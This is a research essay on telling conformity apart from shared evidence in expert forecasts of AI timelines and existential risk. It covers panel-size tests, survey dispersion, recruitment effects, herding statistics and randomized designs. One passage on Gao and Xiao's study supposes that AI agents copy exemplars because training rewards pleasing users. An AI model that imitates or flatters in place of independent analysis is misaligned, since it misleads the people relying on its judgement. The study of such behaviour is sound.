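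All respondents gave the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Let U and L be the average answers in the upper and lower halves. The average distance from the median is (U − L)/2 and the mean is (U + L)/2, so the average distance equals the mean minus L. Since L must be between 0% and 5%, the average distance was between 9 and 14 points in 2022 and between 4 and 9 points in 2023. If L was 2% in both years, the average distance fell from 12 points to 7.

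Dispersion fell by around 40% as the number of respondents rose from 559 to 2,704, which the panel-size test would count as herding. But the game can lower dispersion by at most 0.3% between panels of those sizes, so the fall must have another cause, such as changes in who answered or what they knew.

The same calculation can't determine whether dispersion rose or fell between 2023 and 2024. On the general question about extinction risk, the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3% and the median from 5% to 10%. The average distance from the median was between 11 and 16 points in 2023 and between 8 and 18 points in 2024, so it could have risen or fallen. Since the number of respondents fell from 2,778 to 1,580, the game predicts a rise in dispersion of about 0.02%.

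Panels can differ greatly in spread for reasons other than size. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models answered the general extinction question. Their answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, a fifth of the 23.0 points for the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023. The models had learned from much of the same text, so the gap doesn't show that the researchers wanted to stand apart.

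Kauk also split the models by release date into two groups of about 120. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for the older models and 3.4 for the newer ones, a fall of 38% even though the groups were about the same size. Kauk suggests that newer models may share more training data, including published forecasts, or that their developers may train them in more similar ways.

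## Which features of AI expert communities break the test?

Dispersion among human experts, like that among Kauk's language models, can change for reasons unrelated to panel size or a wish to agree. The game behind the panel-size test leaves out those reasons by assuming that a fixed community of equals makes separate judgements about one quantity from the same public evidence, and that every member knows the community's size. AI experts violate every part of this assumption. Some of the violations would hide real herding, and others would change dispersion in ways a researcher could mistake for herding or anti-herding.

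### Nobody has an average to move

In the game, conformists shade their answers less in a small panel because they know how far their own answer shifts the average. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so a respondent can't tell how many others will answer the same one, and her behaviour depends on the panel size she imagines. In the standard example, with r = 0.5 and both precisions at 1, five people who know their panel's size have a dispersion of 3.8 years. If panelists instead imagine hundreds of others, the dispersion is 3.3 years, whether the panel has five people or fifty. Comparing those two panels would show no effect of panel size, even though both herd.

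Organisers also tend to publish medians. Murphy and colleagues report the median expert's answer to most LEAP questions, and Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight (Spiro, 2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*). Suppose five experts say 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2060. If the expert who said 2060 moves to 2059, the mean falls by 0.2 years, so she ends up only 0.8 years closer to it. The median stays at 2040, so she ends up a full year closer to the median, as she would in a panel of five hundred. Only the expert who said 2040 can shift the median with a small change, and she is already at the median. Forecasters who compare themselves with a median therefore have less reason to hold back from moving towards the group in a small panel than the game assumes.

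The game also gives every forecaster the same weight in the average. But people who follow AI timelines defer to a handful of well-known names, and some may want to be near those people's dates instead of the panel's. If a prominent forecaster has published the date g, an expert who wants to be near it minimises the expected value of

(1 − r)(a − θ)² + r(a − g)²

Her best report is (1 − r) times her own expectation of θ, plus r times g. It doesn't depend on panel size, because no member of the panel can change g. With r = 0.5, she reports the date halfway between her best estimate and g. If honest reports would have a dispersion of five years, the actual reports then have a dispersion of 2.5 years at any panel size, so the panel-size test would not detect the conformity.

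The test would also miss followers who change their forecasts when their leaders do. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracked the AGI dates of prominent forecasters and found that they often shifted in the same direction. During 2025, only one forecaster moved to an earlier date, while several moved later, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. Followers who copied these changes would have moved the consensus later and then earlier without changing the spread of forecasts.

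The leaders may have been reacting to the same evidence. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Model, which some well-known forecasters use to estimate when AI will take over coding, originally relied on METR's time horizons. An expert who defers to that model has much the same evidence as one who reads METR's results herself.

### News arrives while the panel grows

The test compares panels that have the same public evidence. AI surveys have grown while public evidence about AI has also grown quickly. Better public evidence brings honest forecasts closer together, just as conformity does.

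Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. With r = 0.5 and both precisions at 1, the game predicts that this increase would reduce dispersion by 0.07%. Honest experts would produce the same fall if their public evidence became 0.13% more precise. The actual change in evidence was surely far larger, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027. A year later they expected it by 2025, and 80,000 Hours notes that AI could perhaps do it already. A researcher who attributed a fall in dispersion over that year to panel size would mistake the effect of new evidence for herding.

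Public evidence can also change while a survey is open. The Forecasting Research Institute's eighth LEAP survey, which asked panellists to predict METR's record at the end of the year, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On Friday 8 May, METR published its result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes a weekend of argument on X about METR's findings.

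From 8 May, any answer below 3.1 hours was almost certain to be wrong, because the year-end record can't be lower than one already set unless METR revises it. The public's median answer was 3 hours, so at least half of the public's answers were already too low when the survey closed. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, only 18 minutes above the new record with more than seven months of the year left. This suggests that most experts had answered before 8 May or hadn't heard the news.

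The effect on dispersion depends on how many people answer after the news. Suppose people who answer before it give answers that average 3.5 hours with a standard deviation of 1 hour, and people who answer after it give answers that average 5 hours with a standard deviation of 0.8. Dispersion is 1 hour if everyone answers before the news and 0.8 hours if everyone answers after it. If a fifth of the panel answers after it, dispersion rises to 1.13 hours because the panel contains two groups with different averages. Keeping the survey open for a few more days would therefore produce a larger and more dispersed panel, which looks like anti-herding, while running a larger survey a month later would produce a less dispersed panel, which looks like herding.

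Organisers can't easily plan around such news. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it may take some time to measure a new model and may skip some models.

Organisers supply public signals too. LEAP shows panellists a baseline figure with each question where one exists. For the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, it showed 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, nine times the baseline shown. Any panellists who reached 18% by assuming ninefold growth would have said 37% if they had seen the corrected baseline. The shared figure would have made their answers similar and wrong by the same factor, even if none of them wanted to agree. This wouldn't mislead a researcher who compared panels that saw the same figure. But if an organiser added baselines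 as a survey grew, dispersion would probably fall, and the test would count that as herding.

### Camps

The game has one community whose evidence scatters around a single truth. Suppose instead that an expert panel has two equal camps, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2050, and that dates within each camp have a standard deviation of three years. Each camp's centre is ten years from the overall mean of 2040, so the panel's standard deviation is √(10² + 3²), or 10.4 years. If the members of each camp then conform to one another until the standard deviation within each camp is one year, the panel's standard deviation becomes √(10² + 1²), or 10.05 years. The standard deviation has fallen by two thirds within each camp but by less than 4% across the panel.

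A modest change in the relative size of the camps would have the same effect. If 64% of the panel belonged to one camp and 36% to the other, with no conformity, the total would also be about 10.05 years. A researcher who had only the total could not tell severe herding inside the camps from a slight shift in who answered.

There is some evidence that AI experts form camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster tended to expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. People in the other tended to be concerned about catastrophic risk and to believe that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly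 agree), safety researchers gave an average of 1.9 to the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, while academics gave it 3.2.

The survey had a response rate of 10%, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. Correlated beliefs also don't prove that there are two separate groups, since people could be spread evenly between the extremes. Adamczewski found that the probabilities of full automation by 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, which is better evidence for separate groups in timeline forecasts.

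Camps can also react differently to the same news. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 at one point, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks indicate general ability, so a strong benchmark result should move someone like Lifland more than someone like Erdil. If it moved the first camp in the example from 2030 to 2029 and did not move the second, dispersion would rise from 10.4 to 10.9 years. If the panel had grown in the meantime, the test would indicate anti-herding.

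Job titles are unlikely to reveal who belongs to which camp. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant. Sorting people by their AGI dates would not work either, because splitting any panel into early and late forecasters makes it look less dispersed. A researcher would have to sort them by something they said before forecasting, such as how much they trust benchmarks.

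### Recruitment and drop-out

A panel usually grows because its organisers look for new kinds of people. Murphy and colleagues started with a list of 1,773 experts and widened it to 4,013 when too few agreed to take part. The share of computer scientists on the list fell from 26% to 18%, and the share from industry rose from 32% to 41%. Policy specialists made up 22% of the widened list but 34% of those on it who took part. Recommendations from invited experts added 172 people to the invitations.

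If people recommend colleagues who think as they do, a panel that grows through recommendations will give less spread-out answers, and the test will indicate herding. Organisers who expand a panel into new fields will probably get more spread-out answers, so the test will indicate anti-herding.

Some kinds of people are also more willing to answer. About 28% of LEAP's respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Suppose people with these ties expected AGI in 2035 on average and everyone else in 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years in each group. Doubling their share from 14% to 28% would raise dispersion from 11.3 to 12.1 years, or 7%. That increase is far larger than the game can produce in a panel of several hundred.

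The real gap may well be smaller than 15 years. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight, to match their share of the invitations, the main results hardly changed. But those results are mostly medians, and a median can stay the same while the answers around it spread out.

Experts also leave panels, and 23% fewer completed the second LEAP survey than the first. In the most extreme case, those who left would be the experts with the earliest and latest dates, in equal numbers. If the dates were normally distributed, dispersion would then fall by 37%. Dispersion and panel size would fall together, which is also the pattern produced by people who gain by giving forecasts that differ from others'.

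Following the same people from survey to survey avoids these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it compared the first and eighth surveys using the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both. But a panel of the same people always has the same size, so there are no different sizes for the test to compare.

### One word, several forecasts

People who forecast AGI may not be forecasting the same thing. The Institute's post on its 2026 survey gives two definitions. The question used the 90th-percentile professional as its standard, while a footnote describes the first commercial system to exceed top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. The AI Futures Model used an earlier milestone, an AI so useful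 for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

Suppose every member of a large panel expects AI to reach a coding milestone in 2030, to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in 2036 and to outperform the best humans in 2042. If a third of the panel uses "AGI" to mean each of these milestones, their AGI forecasts have a standard deviation of 4.9 years, even though they all agree on when each milestone will be reached.

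This extra spread makes real herding harder to detect. Among the conformists in the standard example, dispersion falls by 10% between a panel of five and a panel of thirty, from 3.8 to 3.4 years. If an equal mix of the three definitions adds the same variance to both panels, dispersion falls by less than 4%, from 6.2 to 6.0 years. If the five work at one company and share a definition, while the thirty come from many places and use different definitions, dispersion rises from 3.8 to 6.0 years, and the test would indicate anti-herding even though the panelists are conformists.

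Precise questions help but may not be enough. Murphy and colleagues wrote detailed criteria for each question but still had to drop one, about the use of AI in school lessons, because so many people misunderstood it.

### Experts who ask the same AI model

The game assumes that each forecaster has some evidence of their own. Experts who ask an AI model for a forecast before giving theirs may have more evidence in common than they realise. They have some reason to ask, since *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI forecasting system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions. Some organisers may also bring a model into the panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes Real-Time AI Delphi, which uses generative AI to help panel members reach a consensus.

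Experts who ask a model are usually deferring to it rather than herding strategically, but deference lowers dispersion in the same way. Suppose experts' own estimates have a standard deviation of five years, and half the panel moves 40% of the way toward one model's answer, which matches the panel's average. The standard deviation among those who asked falls to three years, and the whole panel's falls to 4.1 years, or by 18%. If nobody had used a model in an earlier, smaller survey, the test would indicate herding. The spread would rise only if the model's answer were more than 14 years from the panel's average.

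Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, found that GPT-4o added very little variety when it answered as different experts. They gave it descriptions of 2,368 people with expertise in economics and had it answer as each of them in 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, between 2013 and 2025. The median forecast of these personas was about as accurate as that of the human panel. But for the following year's inflation, the standard deviation was typically 0.04 percentage points among the personas and 0.24 among the human forecasters. In most of the comparisons, the middle half of the personas typically gave identical forecasts. Leaving out the descriptions made no significant difference to accuracy.

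The personas were one model answering the same question repeatedly, with the same data and press release in its instructions. Human experts who consult the model have their own evidence and can ignore its advice. The result therefore shows the dispersion in the extreme case where every panel member reports the model's answer unchanged.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents, running on two of Anthropic's models, test six hypotheses about trading in a large American investment fund. The agents all had the same data but chose different methods, so their estimates differed. After other AI agents gave them written reviews, 42% of the agents changed the measure they used, but the spread of estimates stayed almost unchanged. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the range containing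 the middle half of the estimates shrank by 80–99%.

Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were mostly imitating. For the hypothesis about trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to counting shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars, without any analytical reason. Across all the agents, the spread rose for some hypotheses and fell for others. A researcher looking only at the overall spread could have missed the copying, as in the example of the two camps.

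The number of agents stayed at 150 throughout, so panel size did not cause this collapse. The closest human parallel is a group of experts reading the same few influential reports between two surveys. But AI agents may copy far more readily than people do, since training rewards them for pleasing users. The agents were also estimating past trends and had no reputation to protect. The experiment shows that exemplars can narrow a spread without anyone learning much from them, but not how strongly they affect human forecasters.

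Experts can't restore much variety by consulting models from different companies. Spiro asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and found that the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for the value of a panel, three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

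Some of that 0.77 arises because the models forecast the same events, not because they are alike. An error here is the difference between a probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, and the outcome is the same for both models. If half the events happen, two people who each pick random numbers between 40% and 60% will have errors that correlate at about 0.99. The correlation shows that a user will learn little more from all three models than from one, but it doesn't show that the models copied one another or learned the same mistakes.

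Spiro also tested whether the models influenced people, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The consensus on Metaculus moved toward the models' answers, but the study found no significant movement beyond what the true outcomes could explain. This is weak evidence that people were not influenced, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The comparison also stopped at the first forecast after 1 February 2023, and used models that nobody could have consulted by then. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to defer to AI at the time, because their consensus was more accurate than the best of the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 on the full set of questions.

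Agreement between AI advisers can also make an expert trust them too much. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) compared 928 forecasts from seven investment advisers, all built on Google's Gemini models, with what prices did over the next quarter. When the advisers agreed most, their average forecast missed by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 21.1 when they agreed least. But predicting no change would have missed by 9.9 and 21.2 points, respectively. The advisers agreed more about assets whose prices were easier to predict, and their agreement added no detectable accuracy. Ramdowar has ties to the company that runs the advisers, which makes this unflattering result more credible. An expert who sees several versions of one model agree about AGI may learn even less, because there is no record like past prices to show whether the question is easy.

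### What a better design could fix

Most of these errors arise because panels of different sizes also differ in other ways. Randomly assigning people to small and large panels would prevent that, provided everyone answered the same question on the same days. Camps, recruits, definitions and AI use would then differ between small and large panels only by chance. They would still add to the spread and make a real effect harder to detect, so the organiser would need more people than the earlier calculations suggest. Random assignment would not help if the experts were influenced by prominent forecasters outside the panel.

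| Feature | Direction of error | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents don't know the panel size and can't move the consensus | No signal | Tell members the size, and promise to publish the mean |
| Experts conform to a few prominent forecasters | No signal | Show a prominent forecaster's date to a random half of the panel |
| Public evidence grows with the panel | False herding, or false anti-herding if news arrives while the survey is open | Record when each person answers, and compare panels that answered on the same days |
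| The panel contains camps | No signal if each camp herds internally; either false result if the camps change in size or move apart | Measure dispersion within camps, sorting people by an earlier question |
| Recruitment and drop-out change the mix of people | False herding or false anti-herding | Assign people to panel sizes at random, and report who drops out |
| Experts have different definitions of AGI | A weaker signal, or false anti-herding if larger panels mix more definitions | Use one definition, and ask respondents to restate it |
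| Experts consult the same AI models | False herding if AI use grows with the panel; no signal if it doesn't | Collect each forecast before and after the expert consults a model, and ask which one |

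## What other evidence separates conformity from shared information?

Researchers can also look for herding without changing the size of a panel. They can compare forecasts with what later happened, ask forecasters how uncertain they are, or hide the consensus from some of them. AI panels already collect a lot of data on uncertainty, but most of their questions have no outcome yet.

### Comparing errors with disagreement

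In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud define the herding ratio as the typical error of the consensus divided by the dispersion of the forecasts. They argue that rational forecasters would disagree about as much as they err, giving a ratio of about 1, and that only copying can explain a much larger one. They found a ratio of about 10 for large American companies, 7 for companies in the European Union, 20 for Britain and Japan, and 40 for all the American companies in their data.

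Marinovic and colleagues' objection that poor private signals can produce a high ratio without herding seems to apply to these analysts. A year before results came out, their forecasts had about the same error as assuming that a company would repeat its last earnings, and more bias.

In 2006, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati proposed a statistic that still works when the whole panel shares an error. As Clements (2018) explains in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, a researcher finds the share of forecasts above the consensus that turned out too high and the share of forecasts below the consensus that turned out too low, then averages the two. An honest forecaster is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the average should be one half. A herder whose best estimate is 60% when the consensus is 50% might report 55%. The outcome will be above 55% more often than not, so her forecast will be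 too high less than half the time. An average below one half therefore indicates herding, and an average above one half indicates anti-herding.

Suppose five experts forecast that AI will score 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 18% on a benchmark, and it scores 60%. The consensus of 14% is wrong by 46 points. Dividing that error by the population standard deviation of the forecasts, 2.8 points, gives a herding ratio of about 16. By Guedj and Bouchaud's argument, this is strong evidence of copying. But the other statistic is one half, because it averages the share of forecasts above the consensus that were too high (0) and the share below it that were too low (1).

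That does not show that the experts were honest. They would have reported the same five numbers if their best estimates were 6%, 10%, 14%, 18% and 22% and each had moved halfway to the consensus. The statistic can never fall below one half on a single question. If the outcome is above the consensus, for example, every forecast below the consensus is too low, which alone brings the average to at least one half. A researcher needs many questions, and a consensus that people could see before they answered, such as the result of the last survey.

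Using the panel's own average instead gives badly misleading results when everyone answers at once. The table shows what the statistic would be over many questions for very large panels in the standard example, with both signals at a precision of 1.

| Consensus used in the calculation | r = 0.5 (gain by agreeing) | r = 0 (honest) | r = −0.5 (gain by standing apart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public signal | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
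| The panel's own average | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

When the test uses the panel's own average as the consensus, even the conformists appear to anti-herd. An honest forecaster above that average is there because her private signal was higher than most, and such a signal is usually too high. Clements finds the same problem in a regression version of the test, in which a researcher who assumes that forecasters knew the current consensus will find anti-herding whether or not there is any.

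### Noise makes the tests disagree

Another common test checks whether people revise their forecasts toward the consensus. Clements shows that noise can make this test and the statistic above give opposite results for the same honest forecasters. He uses "noise" to mean any part of a forecast that makes it less accurate, such as a careless answer, too much weight on one's own evidence or a fixed belief about the long-run outcome.

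Suppose the consensus forecast for a benchmark score is 50%. An expert's own view is also 50%, but she answers in a hurry and writes 60%. A month later she thinks more carefully and writes 50%. The revision test counts her as a herder because she moved toward the consensus. If the score turns out to be 52%, the other test counts her first forecast as evidence of anti-herding, because it was above the consensus and too high.

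Noise can also hide real herding. The conformists in the table have a statistic of 0.40 when the consensus is the public signal. If each of them adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3.3 years, as large as the dispersion of their forecasts without noise, the statistic rises to exactly 0.50. With more noise, they appear to anti-herd.

Clements found this pattern among American economic forecasters. The revision test classed around 60% of them as herders on inflation, while the regression version of the statistic classed about half as anti-herders. He concludes that the evidence for either behavior is "far from compelling".

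AI forecasts contain noise. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning problems on which the highest possible average score is about 1.82, according to Epoch AI, yet some people forecast a 2025 record above that. Others gave low forecasts and explained them with remarks such as "this was a naive guess".

Clements also identifies a version of the revision test that noise does not affect. The researcher checks whether the last consensus helps predict a forecaster's new answer after controlling for how far her old answer was from that consensus. But this version fails if forecasters can never observe exactly what they are forecasting, because other people's forecasts then contain useful evidence, and an earlier consensus still predicts where an honest forecaster will move. AI fits this case well, since people can only estimate general ability from imperfect benchmarks.

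### When experts miss AI progress together

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from 2022 with outcomes. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Both groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

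| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage discussion process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants had plenty of opportunity to herd, but there are better explanations for their forecasting miss.

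All four outcomes may have had the same cause. If they were unrelated, the experts' probabilities would imply a 0.2% chance that all four would happen. If one general advance in language models produced them all, the chance could be as high as 8.6%, the probability the experts gave to the least expected outcome. So the experts may have made the same mistake in every answer, about how fast language models would improve.

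The forecasters also seem to have had weak private evidence, like the stock analysts. Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. People who rely mostly on public evidence will all be wrong when that evidence is misleading.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. So a general fear of naming dramatic figures can't explain the errors.

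There is also some evidence that participants did not simply copy one another. Across the resolved questions, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which could not have happened if everyone had given the same answer. Partial herding is still possible, and would have made the improvement smaller.

Later forecasts missed in both directions. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI reports that their median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and 7 points too high for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model shifted the FrontierMath median within weeks, from about 30% below the result among people who answered before it to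 about 10% above among those who answered afterwards.

Shared information also explains part of that survey's largest miss. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the better baseline. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the miss without any conformity.

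The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a case in which forecasters disagreed but most were too low. In late 2025, the median expert on its LEAP panel forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard coding problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030. Their forecasts were far too spread out for the herding ratio to suggest copying.

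Even accurate forecasts give little evidence about herding. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) opened on Metaculus more than three years before it resolved. The 76 forecasters' final answer was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. But they could change their answers until the day the question closed, so their accuracy mainly shows that they had followed the news. On another question about the same benchmark, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, half of the community's probability lay between 70.7% and 79.5%, and the result was below that range, at 69.6%.

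A researcher using the statistic would need about 190 forecasts with unrelated outcomes to detect conformists like those in the standard example. Thirty-eight questions, only some of them about AI, are too few. Adding people helps much less than adding questions, because everyone who answers the same question is forecasting the same outcome.

### Asking for a range of answers

Forecasters' stated uncertainty can provide evidence about herding before any outcome is known. Satopää and colleagues extend Morris and Shin's game to people who report a whole probability distribution, such as a date with a margin of error. Each person wants a good score once the outcome is known, but also loses points according to how badly their distribution would score if another forecaster's distribution were correct.

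A forecaster who wants both to be accurate and to agree with others can herd in two ways. She can move the centre of her distribution toward the public signal, as in the game with single numbers. She can also widen the distribution, so that other people's forecasts are less surprising under it. The more she wants to agree, the wider her reported distribution is on average.

The four panels below are the large panels from earlier, which all had a dispersion of 3.3 years but for different reasons. A is the precision of public evidence, and B is the precision of private evidence. Stated uncertainty is the standard deviation that a typical member reports for their own forecast.

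| Panel | Stated uncertainty | Disagreement as a share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Conformists with r = 0.5 (A = 1, B = 1) | 8.8 years | 13% |
| Honest, with better public evidence (A = 2, B = 1) | 5.8 years | 25% |
| Honest, with very good private evidence (A = 1, B = 6.85) | 3.6 years | 47% |
| Honest, with poor private evidence (A = 1, B = 0.146) | 9.3 years | 11% |

The last column is based on the variance of the average of everyone's distributions. This variance is the sum of disagreement (the variance of people's central forecasts) and uncertainty (the average variance they state). For example, if one expert says 2035 with a standard deviation of 5 years and another says 2055 with a standard deviation of 15, disagreement contributes 100 to the variance and uncertainty contributes 125, so disagreement makes up 44% of the total.

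In this model, disagreement among honest forecasters is always less than half of the total, because its share is B/(A + 2B). A share above half in a real panel would probably mean that the forecasters were overconfident, anti-herding or divided into camps. A low share could come from herding or from honest forecasters who know little beyond the public evidence.

The conformists are still hard to distinguish from the poorly informed honest panel, whose members state almost as much uncertainty. The remaining clue is that the honest members all state the same uncertainty, while a conformist's depends on how far their private signal is from the public one. It is 8.5 years when the two signals match and 9.2 when they are 20 years apart. This follows from the formula that Satopää and colleagues derive, in which the variance a herder states grows with the square of the distance between the two signals.

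With enough forecasters, this pattern reduces the possible explanations from infinitely many to two. In one simulation, forecasters with r = 0.1 and private and public precisions of 1 were indistinguishable from forecasters with r = 0.31, a private precision of 2.20 and a public precision of 0.64. The explanation with more herding always has better private evidence. If the same people forecast several quantities, know more about some than others, and have the same r for every quantity, only one explanation remains.

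This conclusion depends heavily on the model. An increase from 8.5 to 9.2 years is small, and experts answering honestly could easily produce it. An expert who finds that her own evidence contradicts everyone else's has good reason to doubt both and so state a wider range. Overconfidence narrows the ranges that herding would widen.

AI panels collect the data needed to separate disagreement between forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty. LEAP asks for several points on each person's distribution, Metaculus collects full distributions, and AI Impacts' fixed-probabilities framing gives three points for each respondent. A researcher could use AI Impacts' published individual answers to calculate how much of the total spread comes from disagreement, preferably in log years. A published range for the median person isn't enough, because it leaves out disagreement.

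The AI Digest survey allows a rough check on whether people overstate their uncertainty. Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. If they had herded like the conformists in the table, about 87% of the ranges would have contained it, because the conformists state an uncertainty of 8.8 years when their typical error is 7.5. Epoch AI reports that the actual share was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, which tests computer use, 77% for FrontierMath, 73% for public concern about AI, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average is 77%, slightly below the 80% that honest and well-calibrated people would achieve.

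So these forecasters did not generally overstate their uncertainty. This is weak evidence against herding, since overconfidence could have cancelled the effect of herding and there were only seven outcomes. Only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

### Hiding the consensus

Experiments can show directly how much people's forecasts depend on seeing the consensus. Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. Users normally forecast one after another and can look up earlier forecasts before making their own. The site recorded which pages they viewed.

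Users who looked at earlier forecasts made smaller errors, but the consensus was less accurate when more people had looked. Both effects can arise even if everyone is honest. Suppose three people have equally good private evidence, and the error of each person's evidence has a variance of 1. If they forecast separately, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.33. If instead the second person works out the first person's evidence and averages it with her own, and the third averages all three pieces, the variances of the three forecasts are 1, 0.5 and 0.33. The individual forecasts are better on average, but the average of the three has a variance of 0.46, because the first person's evidence gets 61% of the weight and the third person's only 11%.

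People who choose to look at earlier forecasts may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. The site hid earlier forecasts for randomly chosen companies from randomly chosen users until they had made their own. The researchers matched each of these blind forecasts with one that another user, who could see the earlier forecasts, made within 24 hours. In 62 of the 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 such pairs, the consensus of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings than the consensus of the others.

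Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, which seems too low. If the two kinds of consensus were equally good, the blind one would still do better in at least 62 of 103 comparisons about 2% of the time. The effect is probably real but less certain than they suggest.

They also measured how forecast errors varied with distance from the consensus. For each cent that a blind forecast was above the consensus, it was on average 0.74 cents too high. For users who could see the consensus, the figure was 0.46 cents. Even these users placed their forecasts too far from the consensus, which is anti-herding. This is not surprising, because Estimize gave points for beating Wall Street's forecasts on a scale that rewarded bold ones. Part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.46 also comes from the problem that Clements identified, since blind users could not have taken account of a consensus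 they had not seen.

In a pilot covering 13 companies, many Estimize users revised their blind forecasts as soon as the site showed them the consensus. On average, they gave about 53% of the weight to the consensus and 47% to their own first forecast. The average of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 companies and significantly less accurate for two. Estimize made all first forecasts blind from November 2015.

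Da and Huang also found in the site's ordinary records that people gave more weight to the consensus when it included forecasts by influential users. That suggests they were deferring to people whose judgement they trusted. The experiment shows that seeing other forecasts changes what people report, but not whether they were learning from those forecasts or wanted to agree with them. To tell these apart, an organiser would also have to vary what forecasters gain by agreeing.

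### A trial for an AI panel

An AI forecasting panel could separate conformity from shared information by randomly varying what its members see, how large they think the panel is, and whether their names are published with their answers. Everyone would answer the same questions on the same days and give a central forecast and a range. Some questions should resolve within a year so that the organisers can also compare accuracy.

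Before answering, half of the members would each see the median answer of a different group of 20 people drawn at random from the last survey, and the organisers would tell them how the group was chosen. These medians would differ a good deal by chance. If answers varied as much as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about two thirds of the groups would have medians between 15 and 26 years for high-level machine intelligence. If members who saw a median ten years later gave answers two years later on average, they would be giving the median a weight of 20%.

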